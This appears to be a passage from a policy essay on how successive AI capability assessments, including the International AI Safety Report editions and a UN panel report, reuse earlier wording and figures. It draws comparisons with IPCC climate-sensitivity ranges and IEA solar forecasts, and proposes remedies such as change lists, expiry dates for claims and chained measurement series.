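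Some of the climate scientists proposed more radical changes. Hansen accepted that the IPCC needed to be cautious, but suggested that the US National Academy of Sciences write a separate report on the ice sheets in plain language. According to Grist, Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted smaller groups, perhaps even competing teams, to write more short, specialised reports, and wanted a full consensus assessment no more than once a decade.

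For AI, two teams of five could assess the same question separately and publish their answers side by side. The lowest view among its members would limit each team less than it would a panel of 40 that had to agree unanimously, and officials would see where the evidence supported more than one answer. But neither team would have the authority of a panel that the General Assembly had appointed, and a ministry that disliked one team's conclusions could cite the other's.

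## Reuse of earlier official texts and figures

Teams that produce a regular report usually start from the previous edition. This saves work but can lead to anchoring, where they adjust an earlier figure or text too little when new evidence arrives. The report can then understate AI capability even if the team has read all the latest results. Two new teams would have the advantage of starting without last year's report.

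### Why old wording survives

Reviewers, government nominees and the chair have already accepted every sentence in the previous edition, so a writer can repeat one without justifying it. If she changes it, she needs a source for the new wording, the reviewers have to check it, and a ministry that quoted the old version may ask why it changed.

Gradual changes are the easiest to miss. If the true value grows by 10% a month, correcting the figure after one month hardly seems worth an argument. After eight months the true value has more than doubled, but no one had a strong reason to reopen the passage in any single month.

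Keeping old wording also has benefits. Dozens of people have checked it for mistakes, and readers can assume that a new sentence means something has changed. These benefits probably outweigh the risk of anchoring when the subject changes slowly.

### A range that lasted for decades

The best-documented case is the estimate of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated it at 1.5 to 4.5°C. The committee relied mainly on two groups' models, which gave about 2 and 4°C, and widened that range by roughly half a degree at each end.

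The IPCC used the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. In *Anchoring Devices in Science for Policy* (1998), van der Sluijs, van Eijndhoven and colleagues examined how the range had survived while the science behind it changed. They found that its meaning had shifted between the spread of model results and the judgment of experts. They argued that the stable numbers helped hold together a group of scientists and officials who disagreed about much else.

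The IPCC's wording in 1990 shows that the burden of proof was on changing the earlier range. Its models then gave results from 1.9 to 5.2°C, but the IPCC concluded that they did not justify altering the "previously accepted range". It didn't ask which range it would have chosen if nobody had published one before.

But the evidence may have supported the old range all along. Much of the uncertainty came from clouds, which models continued to represent in different ways. The IPCC was also willing to change the range, raising the lower limit to 2°C in 2007 and returning it to 1.5°C in 2013 after studies of recent warming pointed to lower values.

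In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C, after researchers had combined evidence from physical processes, recorded temperatures and ancient climates, notably in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood et al., 2020). The new range was half as wide as Charney's and lay inside it, and the best estimate was 3°C, the middle of his range. The IPCC might have been able to narrow the range sooner, but the range it had been repeating was not a mistake.

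Climate sensitivity is also a roughly fixed property of the Earth, so an estimate from 1979 can still be right in 2021. But AI capability keeps rising, so a capability figure that reports repeat for 40 months will almost certainly be wrong.

### A test for slow updating

Economists have a test for whether forecasters make full use of new information. Coibion and Gorodnichenko set it out in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). It requires at least two successive forecasts of the same outcome, and many such pairs. The researcher then fits the line

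outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracket on the right is the latest revision. If forecasters use new information fully, the size of a revision does not predict the remaining error, and b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to exceed the revised forecast after an upward revision, so the forecasters should have revised further. A negative b means that they overreacted.

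Suppose a panel forecasts 100, and new evidence then points to 200. The panel moves only to 150, and the outcome is 200. The revision is 50 and the remaining error is also 50. More generally, if forecasters take in a share s of the news, they leave out 1 − s, which gives

b = (1 − s)/s, and therefore s = 1/(1 + b).

When the slope b is 1, forecasts reflect half of the new information, and when it is 3, they reflect a quarter. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of about 1.2 for professional forecasts of US inflation, so the average forecast reflected about 45% of the new information.

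Those forecasters had no official text to protect, which is one reason a positive slope doesn't prove anchoring on a text. The average forecast also moves slowly if some people update only occasionally. It can even lag behind what the group collectively knows when each person has different, unreliable information and rightly adjusts cautiously. In a short series, a run of surprises in one direction can produce a positive slope by chance.

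An experiment would provide better evidence of anchoring. Researchers could give two groups of experts the same new results but show only one group the earlier report. If that group's estimates were closer to the old figures, the earlier report would be the likely reason.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy countries, repeatedly revised its solar projections upward during the 2010s. The main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* showed yearly additions of solar panels staying nearly constant or growing slowly, while actual additions rose from about 17 gigawatts in 2010 to more than 100 in 2019. In each new edition, the projection started from a higher level and soon flattened again.

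A positive b would produce upward revisions followed by further shortfalls, but the regression also has to separate slow updating from constant bias. If the agency's forecasts had always been 30 gigawatts too low, regardless of the size of its latest revision, a would be 30 and b would be zero. Telling the two apart would take many editions, and because successive editions share most of their assumptions, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

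The IEA replies that its scenarios are not forecasts. The main one shows what would happen under policies that governments have already adopted or announced, so it deliberately leaves out later subsidies. This is a fair defence of any single edition, but it is less helpful to a reader who needs to know what will probably happen. Governments kept adding support for solar power, and leaving that support out made the figures too low year after year.

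The agency also publishes five-year renewable energy outlooks that it does call forecasts. In *Renewables 2022* it raised its growth forecast by almost 30% in a single year, its largest upward revision until then, partly because governments had adopted new policies during the energy crisis. These forecasts would be a fairer subject for the test, but cautious assumptions about costs or policy could still produce a positive slope without any reuse of old text.

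The AI reports provide too few numbers for such a test. The clearest pair of forecasts is for the computing power used to train the largest models by the end of 2026. The interim report of May 2024 projected 40 to 100 times the 2023 level if trends continued. The January 2025 report projected roughly 100 times, the top of the earlier range. This is only one revision, and the error in either forecast can't be calculated until 2026 ends.

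### Four AI texts side by side

The texts can show which passages the writers copied, revised or dropped. The table compares the interim report, the next two editions and the UN panel's report.

| Passage | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future pace of progress | "Slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly" | Same words | From plateauing to rapid acceleration | No such range; "potentially accelerating" |
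| Limit: household robots | Listed | Kept | Kept | Broadened to all physical systems |
| Limit: false statements | Can't "reliably" avoid them | Can't "consistently" avoid them | Can't avoid them "with very high reliability" | Kept, with no standard |
| Limit: new ideas | "Entirely novel complex ideas" | Dropped | Returned, for mathematics and science | Dropped |
| Limit: long projects | Not listed | Multi-day projects | Multi-day projects | "Complex or multi-step projects" |
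| Limit: less common languages | Not listed | Not listed | Added | Kept |
| Doubling time of task length | No data yet | No data yet | 7 months | 4 to 7 months |

The forecast range is the clearest case of copying. The International AI Safety Report repeated the interim report's sentence word for word in January 2025, although the evidence had changed considerably. According to a chart in the same report, the best score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 33% in June 2023 to 49% in May 2024, and then to 70% by September, so the monthly gain had more than tripled. One test can't settle how fast AI will improve, and the range was wide enough to be hard to contradict. Even so, the report could have said that slow progress now looked less likely.

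The summary of the 2025 edition drops an outdated statement from the interim report, where Bengio had written that some experts considered a slowdown "by far most likely". It also places a dagger beside the forecast in its key findings, which directs readers to the chair's note about o3.

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues rewrote the forecast, lowering the bottom of the range from slow progress to a plateau, even though the previous year's progress had been fast. They argued that companies might stop paying for larger training runs if revenue disappointed them, since the largest runs already cost about $500 million in computing power and the next generation might cost $1 billion to $10 billion. An outside reader may find this too cautious, but it was a new argument rather than one reused from 2024.

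The United Nations panel replaced the range with short-, medium- and long-term stages of development, ending with systems that improve themselves. Readers can't mistake these stages for the old forecast, but they can't check them either, because the panel gave no dates.

### Limits that stayed for good reasons

Two of the interim report's three limits, on household robots and false statements, appear in some form in all four texts. The limit on robots still applied when checked against newer evidence, although its repetition looks like anchoring. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues kept the explanation for it almost unchanged, that general-purpose AI was hard to integrate with motor control systems, but added recent research on training robots with video. By 2026 they had replaced the explanation with results from newer models, which still handled unusual objects and unexpected events badly.

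The wording on false statements changed less obviously, from "reliably" to "very high reliability". The new standard is tougher, so the limit could stay on the list even as models became more accurate. The tougher standard may be right for hospitals and courts. But no edition gives an error rate beside the item, so a reader comparing the lists can't tell whether AI improved between them.

The limit on new ideas was dropped in January 2025 and returned in narrower form a year later, which is the opposite of anchoring. The lists don't explain either decision. The earlier criticism of that item in the 2026 edition therefore can't simply be that an old line was left in.

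The United Nations panel would have described long projects more accurately if it had copied earlier wording. Two earlier texts, one by Bengio and one by Bengio and colleagues, specified projects of several days. The panel replaced this with the looser phrase "complex or multi-step projects", which is a mild understatement.

All three editions of the International AI Safety Report introduce their lists with the claim that "most experts agree", and none gives a survey or a count beside it. The claim may have been true each time, but readers can't tell whether anyone asked the experts again.

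### Old rates of growth

An estimate of the speed of progress can go out of date even when every measurement behind it is correct. In October 2025, Bengio reported that the 50% time horizon had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is at least 2.7 doublings, which gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months or less. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues based their projections on a doubling time of seven months.

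Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a 4.4-month doubling time multiplies it by about 44.

There were good reasons to keep the slower rate. It was based on six years of data and described the 80% horizon, while the October comparison covered only one year and used the 50% horizon. A single year's growth also depends heavily on the estimates for two models, both of which are uncertain. But the writers had themselves published evidence of faster growth and could have printed a second projection beside the first.

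The United Nations panel did include a faster rate, but its summary blurs the change by giving the doubling time as four to seven months. An official reading this will probably take seven months as a cautious estimate of the current rate, although the panel's own chart shows that it is close to the rate before progress sped up. Older figures can remain in a report this way, as one end of a range.

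Some less prominent numbers also lasted. The interim report and the 2025 edition both state that the computing power used to train leading models was growing fourfold a year, and the 2026 edition raises this to fivefold. That revision triples the growth over five years, from about 1,000 times to about 3,000 times. The estimate for the growth of training datasets stayed at 2.5 times a year in all three reports. It may well have been correct each time, since it is a long-run average, but readers can't tell from an unchanged number whether anyone rechecked it.

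Reuse probably made only a few passages in the four texts less accurate. The writers revised most of what they said about capability. Anchoring therefore looks like a smaller cause of lag than the long time that reports stay in use, at least in these two young series. Older series have had more time to accumulate wording that nobody wants to reopen.

### The people who carry the wording

Nearly the same people produced the interim report and the 2025 edition. All 17 of the interim report's writers, including its scientific lead, also worked on the 2025 edition. The advisory panel kept 30 of its 32 members, so most of those who judged the new text had already approved the old one.

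The writing team changed much more in 2026 than in 2025. Only 13 of the 33 writers in 2026 had written for the previous edition, and both lead writers and all three chapter leads were new. The forecast and the list of limits also changed more that year. This fits the idea that new writers are less attached to old wording, but two transitions are weak evidence. The text may also have changed less in 2025 because that edition was always meant to complete the interim report, and more in 2026 because the team had longer to rewrite.

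Bengio leads both the series and the UN panel, and four other people link the two. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for the interim report and the 2025 edition. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras was India's nominee for those two editions. Teresa Ludermir of the Federal University of Pernambuco advised all three editions, and Bernhard Schölkopf of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen advised the last two.

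They and Bengio make up an eighth of the UN panel, too few to impose wording on the other 35 members, though a co-chair has more influence than an ordinary member. At least one idea did carry over between the series. In 2025 Bengio used the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof, and the UN panel uses the same term in its summary. Reusing the term doesn't make either series' account of AI less current.

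Overlap in panel membership can also speed up revision. Someone who helped write an old passage knows how weak its evidence was and which newer study would replace it. A panel of newcomers might copy the passage because it came from a respected source.

### Making repetition need a reason

The most direct remedy is to write the capability sections from scratch. Two writers could produce a new list of abilities and limits from recent evidence before looking at the previous one, and the team could then examine the differences. This would take perhaps a few weeks if it covered only the lists and forecasts. Redrafting everything would take far more work and discard explanations that are still correct. It would also reopen arguments the reviewers had settled, which could delay the report.

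Listing the changes since the last edition takes less work. The International AI Safety Report already does some of this. The 2025 edition highlights developments since the interim report, and Bengio and colleagues include an update in each section and a passage on changes since 2025. These passages mainly describe what has happened in AI and don't list the earlier claims the writers have withdrawn, so the limit on new ideas could disappear and return without comment.

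A list of only the changes could make anchoring worse, because every change would be visible and need defending, while writers could still repeat old claims without explanation. The list should therefore also include the main claims that stayed the same, each with the date and evidence of the latest check. An entry could be as short as "Household robots: kept, rechecked in November with newer models."

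Expiry dates would help after publication. For a measured capability, the writers could decide how large an error they would tolerate. Let k be that error as a multiple, d the doubling time and a the age of the evidence at publication. The figure should then expire

T = d × log₂(k) − a

after publication. If the writers tolerate a twofold error, a fresh figure lasts for four to seven months. The 2026 edition's half-hour figure for coding agents, which was probably six months old at publication, would have expired two months before the report came out at the faster rate, or one month after at the slower one.

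This formula doesn't work for claims that AI can't do something, which need a review date instead. In both 2024 and 2025, Bengio's summaries reported "broad consensus" that current AI lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. A label such as "review after any serious incident, or by July" would have shown readers how long to rely on that sentence. The 2025 edition used daggers to mark passages that the o3 results might have overtaken, which shows that such labels are practical.

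A claim can remain true after its label expires. Charney's range would have expired many times, and each renewal would have taken work. Opponents of regulation might also quote an expired label as proof that a whole report is obsolete. The secretariat would therefore have to renew or replace expired claims promptly, perhaps in the Key Updates. The United Nations panel has promised to update its report progressively during the year and could do the same in those updates.

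The main drawback of this revision is that editions become harder to compare. In 2025 Bengio projected that training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2023. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues projected about 3,000 times as much as "today". The second number is smaller but implies faster growth, because it starts two years later. The same chapter says a 125-fold increase by 2030 is possible without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. An official who put the three numbers in a briefing could easily conclude that the experts had become more pessimistic about growth.

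Statistical agencies face this problem whenever they change how they measure prices. They often calculate the old and new versions for the same period and use the ratio to connect the two series. AI reports could do the same. If an old set of tasks gives a model a time horizon of two hours and a new set gives it two and a half, readers can divide later results by 1.25 to compare them roughly with the old series. The ratio may change for much stronger models, so the secretariat would have to recheck it for each edition.
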